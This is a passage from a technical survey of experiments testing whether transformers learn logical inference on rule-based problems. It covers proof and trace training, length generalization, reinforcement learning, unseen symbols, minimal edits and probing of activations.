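| RP | LP | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
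| RP-balance | LP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 99.99 |

SIP-BART scored at least 99.8% on every pairing of training and test data, while WP-BART transferred about as badly as BERT. WP-BART also did worse than BERT on problems from the sampler it was trained on. After training on RP, it got only 84.3% of RP problems right at depth 0, where the query is either one of the listed facts or not provable. It had evidently not learned to write proofs reliably, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain its failures on other samplers.

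The two models also differed in more than the length of their output. Enström and colleagues produced WP-BART's proofs by backward chaining, which works from the query towards the facts, and SIP-BART's steps by forward chaining. SIP-BART also had almost five times as many training examples. The researchers suggest that this helped, and that the "failed" proofs of false queries may have been hard for WP-BART to learn. The results therefore don't show that whole proofs are poor training data in general.

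### How WP-BART missed deep proofs

Average accuracy hides a strong bias in the LP-trained WP-BART. The next table shows its results on RP, in percent.

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100 | 99.9 | 83.3 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| True queries that it labelled true | 100 | 100 | 74 | 35 | 18 | 7 | 3 |

At depth 6, WP-BART recognized only 3% of the true queries. It still scored 76.5% because about 76% of the queries at that depth are false, and it labelled nearly all of them correctly.

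Enström and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. False queries become more common as depth increases, so a model can do well by answering "false" whenever a problem looks deep. This is plausible, but their published breakdown by depth is for RP, and this model had learned from LP. The model may instead have answered "false" whenever it failed to find a proof. Its accuracy first drops at depth 2, where RP proofs start to combine given facts with derived ones. LP proofs apparently never have to do this. On LP, the model also missed about 12% of the true queries but almost never labelled a false one true.

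The RP-trained WP-BART had the opposite bias. On LP, it labelled 43% of the false queries true. Training on RP-balance reduced this to 27%, which suggests that WP-BART, like BERT, had partly relied on the number of rules.

SIP-BART avoids the difficulty with combined facts because its program adds each derived fact to the same list as the given ones. Once C is on the list, "if A and C, then D" is a rule with two listed conditions, and the network needs no information about how C was derived.

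### Right answers with invalid steps

When a model writes its steps in a fixed format, a program can check every step, which makes a stricter test possible. Enström and colleagues call a proof consistent if it contains no invalid step and leaves out no necessary one. On every pairing, more than 99% of SIP-BART's proofs were consistent. The researchers sorted the rest into four types of error.

| Error | What the network does | Share of proofs, depending on training and test data |
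|---|---|---|
| Non-existing rule | Writes a rule that isn't in the problem | 0.007% to 0.868% |
| Inapplicable rule | Picks a real rule whose conditions aren't all proved | 0% to 0.018% |
| Spurious match | Writes True before proving the query | 0% to 0.007% |
| Unexhausted search space | Writes False while a rule still applies | 0% to 0.021% |

Each test set had 28,000 problems, so 0.007% is two proofs and 0.868% is 243.

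Most of the non-existing rules were real ones with a condition missing. In the running example, the network might write "if A, then C" instead of "if A and B, then C". If the program accepted this, C would join the facts, the rule for D would apply, and the answer "true" would be right, but only because B happens to be a fact. If B were deleted, the same invalid step would lead to a wrong answer. The network can also answer a false query correctly by stopping too early. If the query is F and the network writes False after deriving C, the answer is correct even though the rule for D still applies. Most errors of this type occurred on false queries.

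Other errors came from BART's pretraining on ordinary English. The network sometimes wrote "courageous" where the rule had "fearless". All the spurious matches also involved synonyms. In one, the network proved "adorable" and stopped, although the query was "cute". The inapplicable rules came instead from the layout of the input. The facts came right after the rules, and the network sometimes mistook the last rule's conclusion for a fact.

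Such errors were most common when the LP-trained model worked on RP-balance, where 0.889% of the proofs contained at least one. Only 0.19% of the answers were wrong, so in almost 200 of the 28,000 problems the model reached the right answer through a faulty proof, which scoring only the answers would have missed.

Training on single steps made the effect of the sampler very small but didn't remove it. Checking the steps showed that the LP-trained model wrote nonexistent rules in 0.036% of LP proofs but in 0.661% of RP proofs, about 18 times as often.

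### A decoder that writes the whole trace

*Beyond Statistical Learning* reports a similar experiment without an outside program. The researchers trained ten-layer decoders on RP problems, either to answer directly or to write a reasoning trace first. The decoders that wrote traces were far more accurate on both RP and LP, scoring 1.0 on RP and 0.999 on LP, or about two errors in 2,048 problems.

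In this format, the trace for the query D reads:

- Facts: A, B. If A and B then C. Newfact: C.
- Facts: A, B, C. If C then D. Newfact: D.
- Facts: A, B, C, D. Answer: yes.

For a false query, the trace continues until no rule adds a new fact, then ends with a statement that no other facts can be proven and the answer "no". The researchers computed the training loss only on the text after the query, so the decoder wasn't trained to predict the randomly generated problem.

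The decoder writes the whole trace, as WP-BART writes the whole proof, yet it transfers almost perfectly. The most obvious difference is that the trace repeats the complete list of facts after every inference, so the decoder needs only the latest list and the rules to choose which rule to apply next. Its traces also follow forward chaining, and the researchers generated new problems throughout training instead of reusing a fixed dataset. They didn't test these differences separately, so we can't tell which mattered most.

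The problems were also smaller than in the original SimpleLogic set, with at most 20 predicates and 40 rules instead of 30 and 120. The result doesn't show how well the decoder would do on the longest original problems, which have three times as many rules to check at each step.

### Why single steps carry over between samplers

A network trained on traces learns to find one rule whose conditions are on the list, copy its conclusion and update the list, rather than perform several rounds of inference at once. It repeats these steps as often as necessary.

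Writing out the steps also makes statistical features less useful. Under RP, the fact that a problem has 80 rules is a good clue to the final answer, but it doesn't show which rule applies next. By the time the model writes its answer, it can usually just check whether the query is on the trace's list of proven facts. A model could still use a statistical feature to decide when to stop searching.

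Single steps also vary less between samplers than whole problems do. RP and LP problems differ in how many predicates remain unproved and in how the proofs are arranged, but in both, each step matches one to three conditions against a list of facts. Training on steps from one sampler therefore prepares a model for the other much better than training on whole problems does.

### Learning a procedure or copying one

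Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model can learn to reason from problems and answers alone. The decoder was trained on reasoning traces, in which a program that already implements forward chaining writes out every step, so its success doesn't overturn their result. It shows that a transformer can learn to carry out a procedure from worked examples, but not that it can discover the procedure without them.

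After training on written-out steps, the decoder comes close to applying forward chaining reliably, at least on problems of the sizes tested. One could say it has learned the method, just as people learn long division from worked examples. But this training doesn't help with tasks for which nobody can write down the correct steps, and those are the tasks where learning from examples alone would be most valuable.

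SIP-BART is weaker evidence about what the network itself can do, because a program stores the facts, applies the rules and controls the loop. The network only selects the next rule and signals when to stop. Enström and colleagues recommend such combinations for robust reasoning, with the network suggesting several rules and the program checking them. But on SimpleLogic, a program that caught all four types of error would make the network unnecessary. To confirm that a search is complete, the program would have to check whether any rule still applies, and a program that can do this can also do forward chaining. The combination is more useful when the input is ordinary language that the program can't parse.

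### Learning long chains from short ones

The experiments don't explain why training finds an inference step that keeps working on longer problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training does find one for a simpler kind of task. Each problem gives a starting value and a sequence of actions, and the model has to write the value after each action.

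This task has two versions. In the first, each action works like turning the hand of a dial by a fixed number of positions. In the second, each action is a shuffle, and the model has to follow one object through a series of shuffles. Variables link the actions and values, as in "b is a turned by two positions", so the model has to find the line that mentions the current variable before it can apply the action.

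The proof concerns a one-layer transformer. The researchers first trained its feed-forward network on chains of length 1, where it learned to apply an action. They then trained the attention on chains of length 2 in the dial task, where it learned to find the right line. The resulting model solves chains of up to about *d*^*c* steps, where *d* is the size of the vocabulary and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. Its error rate shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/*d*.

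Length matters because every extra line takes up a little attention. Applying an action is the same operation in a chain of 5 as in a chain of 100, but the longer chain contains many more irrelevant lines. Training on short dial problems concentrates attention so strongly on the current value and the next action that the model can handle many irrelevant lines.

In the shuffling task, Huang and colleagues could prove only that the model handles chains about twice as long as those in training. Of the 120 possible shuffles of five objects, 24 move an object from one given position to another. The model can therefore get the right value while attending to the wrong line, so training does less to teach it to attend to the correct line. This is the same weakness as reaching a right answer through an invalid step, but it occurs within a single step.

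The researchers tested both tasks with a one-layer transformer trained on chains of length 5. Its accuracy stayed almost perfect up to length 160 on a dial with six positions, but fell at much shorter lengths with shuffles of five objects. The distractors alone probably don't explain the gap, because a random line has a similar chance of giving the right value in both tasks (one in five for the shuffles and one in six for the dial). According to the proof, the network also weighs actions and values less evenly in the shuffling task, which may contribute to the gap.

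Huang and colleagues overcame this limit by having the model label its own training data. They trained the model on length 5, had it write answers for chains of length 10, and then trained it on those answers. After they repeated this for lengths 20 and 40, the model was almost perfect up to length 160, including on shuffles. This works because each model is already accurate at twice its training length, so its labels contain few mistakes.

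The theorems rely on strong assumptions. The vocabulary grows without bound, every line has the same five-part format, and the researchers fixed most of the attention parameters at zero and trained the rest in separate stages. The experiments dropped some of these restrictions, but the task remains much simpler than SimpleLogic. Each step in a chain depends on one earlier value, and exactly one line applies, whereas a SimpleLogic step may depend on three facts, and the model must also detect when no further rule applies.

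### Learning the steps from rewards for answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write steps without showing it example steps. The model writes some text and receives a reward if the final answer is right. Training then makes rewarded texts more likely. The training data again consist of problems and answers, which brings this method closer to the question Zhang and colleagues asked.

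*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method on a task that resembles following rules with a single condition. The input lists, in any order, the arrows of two separate chains with *n* points each, and gives a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting point, and 0 otherwise.

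The reward doesn't favour any particular route, so a model that moved back and forth along the correct chain for a very long time would also get nearly full reward. The researchers still proved that training leads to the direct route, in which every step follows an arrow forward, if the training data include enough easy examples. Easy examples are those that start only a few steps from the end.

Specifically, suppose that a share *c* of the training examples start within some fixed distance of the end, while the others start much further away. To make each step go forward with a probability of at least 1 − ε, training then needs time of the order

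*n*² / (*c* · ε²)

This holds for every starting point, including ones that never occurred in training. But if every training example starts at least a certain fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes until the training time is exponential in *n*.

The reason is that an untrained model often jumps between distant points. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If *h* is the probability of at least one long jump and *S* is the probability of success without any, then

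probability of success = (1 − *h*) · *S* + *h* · ½

On a long route, *h* is almost 1. For example, if each step has a 10% chance of being a long jump, only about 0.5% of 50-step routes avoid one. When *h* is this high, the probability of success is close to ½ whatever the model does, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. On a short route, a few forward steps are often enough to succeed, and the reward makes those steps more likely. The model uses the same parameters at every point in a chain, so what it learns near the end also works far from it.

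The theorem assumes a very simple transformer, with one layer and no softmax, and trains only its attention parameters. It also assumes that the model already steps forward slightly more often than backward, a preference the researchers think of as a product of pretraining. Training therefore amplifies a tendency the model already has. The same pattern appeared in further experiments when the researchers relaxed most of the technical assumptions.

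They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. The test problems all had a complexity of 15, where complexity measures how much reasoning an answer takes.

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on the kind of problem in the test gave by far the worst results. The model trained on complexities 1 to 10 did much better, though it had never seen a problem as hard as those in the test. Greater variety doesn't fully explain this, because easy examples also helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues held the number of complexity levels and the share of the hardest problems constant. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

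Zhang and colleagues gave BERT as many problems of depths 0 and 1 as of depths 5 and 6, so it did not lack easy examples. But BERT wrote no intermediate steps, so training could not reinforce them.

### Using traces to improve direct answers

Training on traces can also help a model that writes no steps at test time. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* describes decoders that learned both to answer RP problems directly and to write out the inference steps. During training, each problem was followed by a direct answer and, separately, by a trace. The researchers blocked attention between the two so the model couldn't copy the answer from the trace. But both tasks used the same parameters, so training on the traces could change how the model computed its direct answers.

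For eight-layer models, this joint training raised the accuracy of direct answers on LP problems of depth up to 6 by an average of 18.9 percentage points, the largest effect of any change tested. Letting every position in the problem attend to every other one, as in BERT, added 8.4 points. Both gains varied a lot between configurations. Larger feed-forward networks brought no clear gain.

The accuracy of the eight-layer models still depended on which sampler generated the problems. With joint training, full attention within the problem and edited copies of the training data, a typical model scored 95% on RP at depth 6 but only 62% on LP. Doubling the length of its vectors made almost no difference. But as the number of layers increased from 8 to 128, direct answers on LP problems up to depth 6 became about as accurate as answers with written steps.

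This is far more layers than the task requires. Zhang and colleagues' construction needs eight layers for depth 6, and the researchers say they can't fully explain why their trained models needed so many more. One possibility they discuss is that the models mix forward chaining with the shortcut of joining rules before applying any facts, which works well only for rules with one condition. Consistent with this, an eight-layer model scored 95% on RP problems of depth 6 with one condition per rule, but 81% with three.

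The researchers also tried a design closer to forward chaining, replacing the eight separate layers with one layer applied eight times. Direct answers on LP improved by 6.8 points on average in the versions with feed-forward networks. Repeating a layer forces the model to use the same operation in every round, much as writing a trace does.

These results come from a simplified setting in which extra labels marked each word as a fact, a condition or a conclusion, so the models had less parsing to learn than BERT did. Joint training also requires traces, so the improvement in direct answers doesn't show that training on problems and answers alone would have been enough. Extra layers helped mostly on problems within the depths covered in training, and on deeper problems the models still did better when they wrote out the steps.

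## Testing with unseen symbols, withheld patterns and small edits

The rule "if C, then D" works the same way whatever C and D stand for. It also works in combinations that a learner has never seen, and irrelevant sentences don't change what follows from it. Researchers can therefore test a model by renaming the propositions, withholding some combination of operators from its training data, or editing one sentence of a problem. A model that had learned the rules of logic would pass all these tests. A model that fails may have learned the wrong rules, but it may also have had trouble reading or writing the symbols.

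### New names for the same problem

In SimpleLogic, the same 150 adjectives appear in training and test problems. A network could score well by learning 150 separate matches ("lonely" with "lonely", "tame" with "tame") without any general ability to match a condition to a fact. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) describes tests of that general ability, called template tasks, which train a network on one set of symbols and test it on another. For example, the network learns to label AA and BB "same" and AB "different", then has to label CC.

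*To See the Unseen* applies this idea to RP-style problems with written traces. Each predicate was a single token, and the researchers kept 100 tokens out of training. They tested ten-layer decoders on 2,048 problems in three versions: with familiar tokens only, with an unseen token as the query, and with unseen tokens for all predicates. The standard decoder did well on familiar tokens but failed on the other two versions.

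In one problem, "enchanting" was a fact, and a rule led from it to the query, an unseen token. The decoder's trace read "if enchanting then perfect", replacing the unseen token with a familiar word, and the decoder answered "no". It seems to have picked the right rule and only got the conclusion wrong. In another problem, the unseen token was itself one of the facts, but the decoder left it out when copying the list and again answered "no". In most of its errors, the decoder likewise answered "no" when the right answer was "yes".

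### Why unseen tokens become hard to tell apart

To choose the next token, a decoder takes the dot product of its final vector, φ, with the output vector of each token in its vocabulary. A larger dot product makes the token more probable. An unseen token is never the right choice in training, so each step pushes its output vector away from φ. The push is almost the same for all unseen tokens. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, also shrinks the random initial differences between their vectors. The vectors therefore end up nearly identical. These decoders also used the same vectors to represent input tokens, so unseen predicates became hard to distinguish in the input as well.

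Lemma 4.1 of the study gives a bound for two tokens that never occur as the right answer, under ordinary gradient descent:

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + η*r*²*p*) × old distance

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and *r* is the maximum length of φ, which layer normalization keeps bounded. *p* is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. The bound guarantees that the vectors move closer together when *r*²*p* is smaller than λ, which happens once the model gives both tokens a low enough probability on every training example.

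If η = 0.1, λ = 0.01, *r* = 10 and *p* = 0.00001, the factor is 1 − 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.9991. The distance is then at most 41% of its initial value after 1,000 steps, and about 1% after 5,000. With *p* = 0.001 the factor would be 1.009, so the lemma would not guarantee that the distance shrinks.

The proof supports a stronger conclusion. The more probable of the two tokens is pushed away from φ more strongly, which brings their scores closer together. The term η*r*²*p* weakens the contraction in the bound, even though the effect it represents helps. As long as η(λ + *r*²*p*) is at most 1, the contraction factor is at most 1 − ηλ, which is 0.999 in both examples. This fits the measurements, in which the vectors of unseen tokens became much more alike than those of familiar ones, even without weight decay. The researchers trained their decoders with AdamW, however, which the lemma doesn't cover.

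### Keeping unseen tokens apart

The researchers tried several remedies. Copy attention adds attention heads that feed the original vectors of input tokens directly into the final vector. When such a head attends to a token, that token becomes more probable as the next output, even if the decoder never produced it in training. Freezing the token vectors at their random starting values prevents the collapse, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Resetting them to new random values every 100 steps also prevents it, and forces the rest of the network to work with whatever vectors it gets. The researchers also varied the number of different predicates in the training data from 150 to 9,600.

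| Token vectors | Standard decoder | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails with any unseen token | Handles one unseen token after training on 9,600 predicates; fails when all are unseen |
| Frozen | Handles unseen tokens | Handles them with higher accuracy, or after training on fewer predicates |
| Reset throughout training | Handles unseen tokens if the training data contain enough predicates | Handles unseen tokens |
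| Reset for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Handles unseen tokens, except after training on only 150 predicates |

With copy attention and ordinary training, the models that saw 600 or 2,400 predicates could also handle a single unseen token early on, but they later lost this ability, so a test halfway through training would have been misleading.

Decoders with the same kind of training on traces could carry out forward chaining with entirely new names once the names stayed distinguishable, so the standard decoder's failure is poor evidence that it couldn't reason. These results also don't show that the standard decoder had already learned a procedure independent of names, because freezing or resetting the vectors changes what the rest of the network learns.

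Freezing made predictions considerably worse in small models trained on ordinary web text, probably because the vectors of ordinary words need to carry meaning. Copy attention made predictions slightly better.

The collapse also occurs in models that people use. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, of which 99 are deliberately unused. The researchers measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

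| Gemma 3 model (instruction-tuned) | Unused tokens | Random used tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

They then trained the 1B model on logic problems with 80 predicates. With adjectives or letters as predicates, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps, but with unused tokens it took about 5,000. The collapse may explain the delay, though the adjectives and letters were also already familiar from earlier training.

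Large language models rarely meet a token they have never seen, because they split an unfamiliar name into familiar pieces. The researchers imitated this by spelling predicates with one token per letter. Models trained on names of up to *n* letters handled new names of those lengths well but did worse on names with one more letter. The models again failed at handling symbols. They often cut the name short, and those trained on longer names also confused predicates that began with the same letters.

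### Names in models that only classify

BERT on SimpleLogic outputs only "true" or "false", so its failures can't come from having to copy an unfamiliar name. Guan and Bradic (2026) analyse this kind of task in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*. They prove that a simplified transformer, in which only the last layer is trained, correctly labels problems with new symbols if accidental overlaps between the names in its training examples change its scores by less than a certain margin.

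Such overlaps are more common when there are fewer names to choose from. Two problems that each use 20 predicates share an average of 2.7 names if the names come from a list of 150, but only 0.04 if the list has 9,600. When many names are shared, a learner can wrongly treat problems as having the same structure because they contain the same words. Guan and Bradic add that the average isn't enough to predict success, because the same number of overlaps can be more or less harmful depending on which examples share names.

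A network can also be designed to ignore names. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) process a problem in several parallel streams, one per symbol. The stream for C represents C as "this symbol" and every other proposition as "another symbol". All streams use the same parameters, so renaming the propositions only changes which stream belongs to which name, and the names in the output change in exactly the same way. The network has this property without training, and it holds for symbols that were not in its training data.

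Such a network would pass every renaming test and could still base its answers on the number of rules, since renaming leaves all counts unchanged. Success with new names rules out memorized associations with particular words, but not reliance on statistical features.

### Combinations withheld from training

A network may also learn each combination of logical operators separately. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) tests for this by removing one combination at a time from the training data. Definite clauses have few operators to combine, so the paper uses full propositional formulas. The network receives a formula, such as "not a, and (b or c)", and outputs truth values that make it true, such as "a false, b true". Any values that make the formula true count as correct. All the formulas can be made true, and they have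 at most five variables and 35 symbols.

Before withholding any patterns, the researchers found that the existing dataset was unbalanced, with the right-hand part of a formula on average twice as long as the left-hand part. A transformer trained on this data scored 94.5% on similar formulas but 56.6% when they swapped the two sides throughout, although "a and b" means the same as "b and a". After training on balanced formulas, it scored 94.6% on them.

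They compared four encoders, each paired with a transformer decoder. One transformer encoder numbered the symbols from left to right, and another used their positions in the formula's tree structure. A graph network passed information only between connected parts of the formula. An LSTM processed the symbols one after another.

| Encoder | New formulas (%) | Longer formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, left-to-right positions | 94.05 | 66.17 |
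| Transformer, tree positions | 91.03 | 77.37 |
| Graph network | 86.98 | 72.30 |
| LSTM | 89.66 | 74.72 |

Langedijk and colleagues then made seven training sets, each without one pattern. Where they could, they replaced the pattern with an equivalent one, for instance "not (a or b)" with "not a, and not b". Otherwise they removed the formulas that contained it. The "exclusive or" in the table is true when exactly one of its two parts is true.

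| Withheld pattern | Share of original formulas containing it | Transformers on this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| not (… and …) | 41% | Large drop |
| not (… or …) | 41% | Large drop |
| not (… exclusive or …) | 25% | Large drop |
| not b | 47% | Little or no drop |
| "and" with a negated left part | 52% | Little or no drop |
| "and" with an "exclusive or" inside | 26% | Little or no drop |
| "if and only if" with a negated part | 49% | Little or no drop |

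The transformers could therefore apply "not" to a variable they had never seen negated, but not to an operator they had never seen negated. Their accuracy on formulas without the withheld pattern stayed the same, so they could still handle "not" and "or" separately and failed only when they had to combine them.

### Why negation generalized worst

The encoders failed on even some of the simplest formulas. For "not (e and b)", the transformer with left-to-right positions answered that both variables were true, the only wrong combination of the four possible. The other three encoders got this right. For "not (a exclusive-or b)", both transformers gave the variables different values, although they have to be equal. The graph network and the LSTM answered correctly. None of the four encoders solved "not (a or b)" after training without that pattern.

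Langedijk and colleagues tested whether the networks were ignoring "not" by deleting it and comparing the answers. The transformer with left-to-right positions was the most likely to give the same answer with and without "not". It had apparently learned a separate way to negate each operator, rather than one operation that reverses whatever follows.

Part of the difference between patterns comes from how easy they are to satisfy by guessing. Three of the four assignments make "not (a and b)" true, but only one makes "not (a or b)" true. On the short formulas used for this comparison, a random partial assignment is right 26% of the time. But guessing doesn't explain why the transformers did so much better on the other four patterns.

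More training data of this kind could not rule out a wrong rule under which "not (a or b)" means "a or b", so the test measures which of the rules that fit the data the network learns. If the network succeeds, it has not memorized how to handle each combination separately, but it could still rely on statistical features that the familiar and withheld patterns share.

LP appears to contain no proofs that combine given and derived facts in one step, so testing LP-trained models on RP also happens to test them on a pattern missing from their training data.

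### Changing one sentence

Renaming preserves the answer, so a model could pass by ignoring the changed words. A minimal pair tests whether the model detects changes that affect the answer. It consists of two nearly identical problems with different answers, as in these versions of the running example with the query D.

| Version | Facts | Rules | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B | 3 | true |
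| Needed fact B deleted | A | 3 | false |
| B replaced by F | A, F | 3 | false |
| Unneeded rule "if E, then F" deleted | A, B | 2 | true |

Replacing B with F breaks the proof of D, as deleting B does, but it doesn't change the number of facts, the number of rules, the branching factor or the number of rules that conclude D. A method based only on these counts therefore can't get both the original and the edited version right. The last row is a control to detect models that change their answer after any edit.

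When an edit reverses a problem's answer, it helps to score the original and edited versions as a pair, which counts as correct only if both answers are right. A program that always answers "true" gets half the problems right but no complete pairs, and random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs. A model that succeeds on the pairs can't be relying only on properties that the edit leaves unchanged. A method that looks only one or two steps back from the query could still succeed, unless some of the edits are further away.

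### Early tests with edited problems

Clark and colleagues had already tested the effect of deleting necessary sentences in 2020. *RobustLR* went further in 2022 by adding a condition to a rule that the proof needed. If the rule "if p, then q" becomes "if p and t, then q", q follows from p and t together but no longer from p alone. Some other edits added "or", and others negated the conclusion.

The models in that study had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00 on problems like those in training. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On the edited sets, after training on all the operators, RoBERTa-large scored 0.47 and the much larger T5-11B scored 0.61, compared with 0.88 for three computer science students. Negation was again the hardest operator. When the researchers left out the answer "unknown", leaving equal numbers of true and false answers, RoBERTa's score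 on the edited problems rose to 0.83, still well below its score on familiar ones.

*Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* combined new names with a small edit, in sets of sentences such as this contradictory one:

- Every artist is a beekeeper.
- Every beekeeper is a carpenter.
- No carpenter is a dentist.
- Some artist is a dentist.

Reversing one sentence to "Every carpenter is a beekeeper" removes the contradiction without changing how often each word appears. The researchers built such problems around chains of two to six sentences, added random sentences as distractors, and used different nouns for training and testing. RoBERTa learned to recognize the contradictions and scored 96% on chains of up to ten sentences. Two other pretrained models failed to learn the task. But the same RoBERTa model scored 54%, close to guessing, on randomly generated sets of sentences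 in the same simple kind of English, although its training had covered every type of contradiction they could contain. RoBERTa had therefore handled new nouns and a decisive one-sentence change without learning a general method.

### Recent deletion tests

In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) compared deleting a redundant rule with deleting an essential one. They counted a problem as solved only if the model answered all its queries correctly.

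| Test problems | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant rule deleted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Essential rule deleted | 29.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Several rules rewritten in equivalent forms | 100% | 64.5% | 99.3% |

All the problems came from a single template, so a model could get the original ones right by memorizing which queries the template makes true. Deleting an essential rule exposes such memorization, unlike deleting a redundant one. GPT-4o, which had no training on the template, did about as well with an essential rule missing (81.8%) as on the original problems (78.9%), so the collapse doesn't happen in all language models.

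The same study reports that BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama solved no problems after a contradictory fact was added. This is weak evidence about their reasoning, because the result depends on a convention that every query becomes false when the premises conflict, whereas in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, tested models on edited problems from ProofWriter, a successor to the RuleTaker data, and from FOLIO, another collection of logic problems in English. Qwen3-1.7B answered 20 of 30 questions correctly before the edits and 14 after them. It was always right when an edit added support for a conclusion and always wrong when an edit removed it. But each model answered the original question before it saw the edited one, so it may have been sticking to its earlier answer. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B got every removal right, but only because it answered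 "uncertain" to every edited question, which happened to be correct for removals. With so few questions, these figures are only suggestive.

Edits can also test the individual steps of a trace. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, gave GPT-4o 50 problems about invented categories ("Alex is a wumpus") and replaced one category name at a time with a new one. In all 150 cases that could be compared, a step's conclusion changed when the replaced name belonged in it. Nakamura classes 66% of the correct solutions as "right answer, wrong reasoning" because some steps stayed the same when the opening premise about Alex changed. But the new name replaced the old one in every premise. If every wumpus is a tumpus, renaming "wumpus" everywhere still leaves Alex a tumpus, so a perfect reasoner would have written the same conclusion. The unchanged steps therefore result from a limitation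 of the test, which Nakamura acknowledges, rather than an error in the model's reasoning.

Some deletions make a question impossible to answer. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models scored almost as well on questions about cause and effect after researchers removed information needed to answer them. The models must have had some other way of arriving at the expected answers. Those questions aren't rule problems, but the same check would work on any dataset where removing information makes the answer impossible to determine.

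### Stability and sensitivity can conflict

Training a model to pass one kind of test can make it worse at another. After Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on edited problems, it solved all of those with an essential rule missing but only 63.5% of those with several rewritten rules. They then penalized it for responding differently to equivalent versions of a rule. This raised its score on problems with rewritten rules to 99.3% but lowered its score on those with a missing rule to 59.0%, because the model had become less sensitive to changes in general, including those that should alter the answer.

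A further round of training, which used forward chaining to check each answer, raised the score for missing rules back to 100% but lowered the score for rewritten rules to 77.3%. The larger Qwen3-8B reached 100% on both after the same sequence of training. By then both models had trained on the same kinds of edits as those in the test, so their scores show that they had learned to handle these edits, but not how they would respond to new kinds.

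## Examining the computation inside trained models

The tests so far compare a model's answers with the correct ones, but different procedures can produce the same answers. For the query D in the running example, forward chaining establishes C before D. A program that searches backwards from D also goes through C, but it never uses the rule "if E, then F". A program that guesses from the number of rules answers without applying any of them. If all three are right on every test problem, they can be distinguished by their intermediate results but not by their scores. A network's activations (the vectors it computes in each layer) may contain traces of such results.

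### Reading activations and changing them

In probing, researchers freeze a trained network, collect its vectors at some layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them, such as whether C is provable. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the vectors contain information about that property, though the network may not use it. In RP data, for example, more predicates tend to be provable when there are more rules, so a probe could do better than chance from the problem's length alone. A powerful probe could even compute the answer on its own, which is one reason to use linear probes.

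In a causal intervention, researchers change a network's activations and measure the effect on its output. A common form is activation patching, which uses two problems that differ in one respect, such as the running example and a version in which F replaces the fact B. Researchers run the network on both problems, copy a vector from the second run into the first, and let the computation continue. If this changes the answer for D from "true" to "false", the answer depends on that vector. Patching supports a stronger claim than probing because it shows that the network uses the information, at least on these problems. However, the copied vector carries everything that differs between the two runs, so a poorly chosen pair of problems can mislead.

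### Early probing studies

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), a Microsoft Research group separate from the designers of SimpleLogic, used probes to follow a chain of reasoning through a network's layers. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, they gave networks shuffled assignments such as "b = −a; a = +1; c = +b". The network had to output the value of every variable, here +1 for a and −1 for b and c. They compared BERT with ALBERT, a similar encoder that applies the same layer repeatedly.

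BERT and ALBERT both learned chains of 12 variables when training covered all 12. When it covered only the first six, BERT did only slightly better than guessing on the seventh, while ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth. The researchers then trained a linear probe at each layer to read the variables' values. If a network resolves the chain at a steady rate, the layer at which a value becomes readable should increase linearly with the variable's position in the chain. ALBERT came closer to this pattern than BERT, though neither matched it exactly.

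Networks trained from scratch also learned the last variable before almost all the others. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been counting minus signs, because that variable appears only once in the text and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. They did not confirm this by intervention.

Researchers tested why pretrained BERT handled longer chains much better than BERT trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained model's attention heads already connected identical words, and others connected neighbouring ones. The researchers then trained a fresh BERT on random data until its heads imitated these two patterns, which gave it much of the same advantage. Pretraining can therefore help with a logic task without teaching logic.

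In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) used probes to test whether training on one logic dataset helps with another. They trained 21 encoders on four datasets, including SimpleLogic and RuleTaker. To examine RoBERTa-large more closely, they froze each trained version of it and trained a new probe on its final vector for the special token at the start of the input. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

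| RoBERTa-large trained on | Probe accuracy on RuleTaker | Probe accuracy on SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|
| No logic dataset | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| RuleTaker | 99.4 | 62.9 |
| SimpleLogic | 51.0 | 92.4 |

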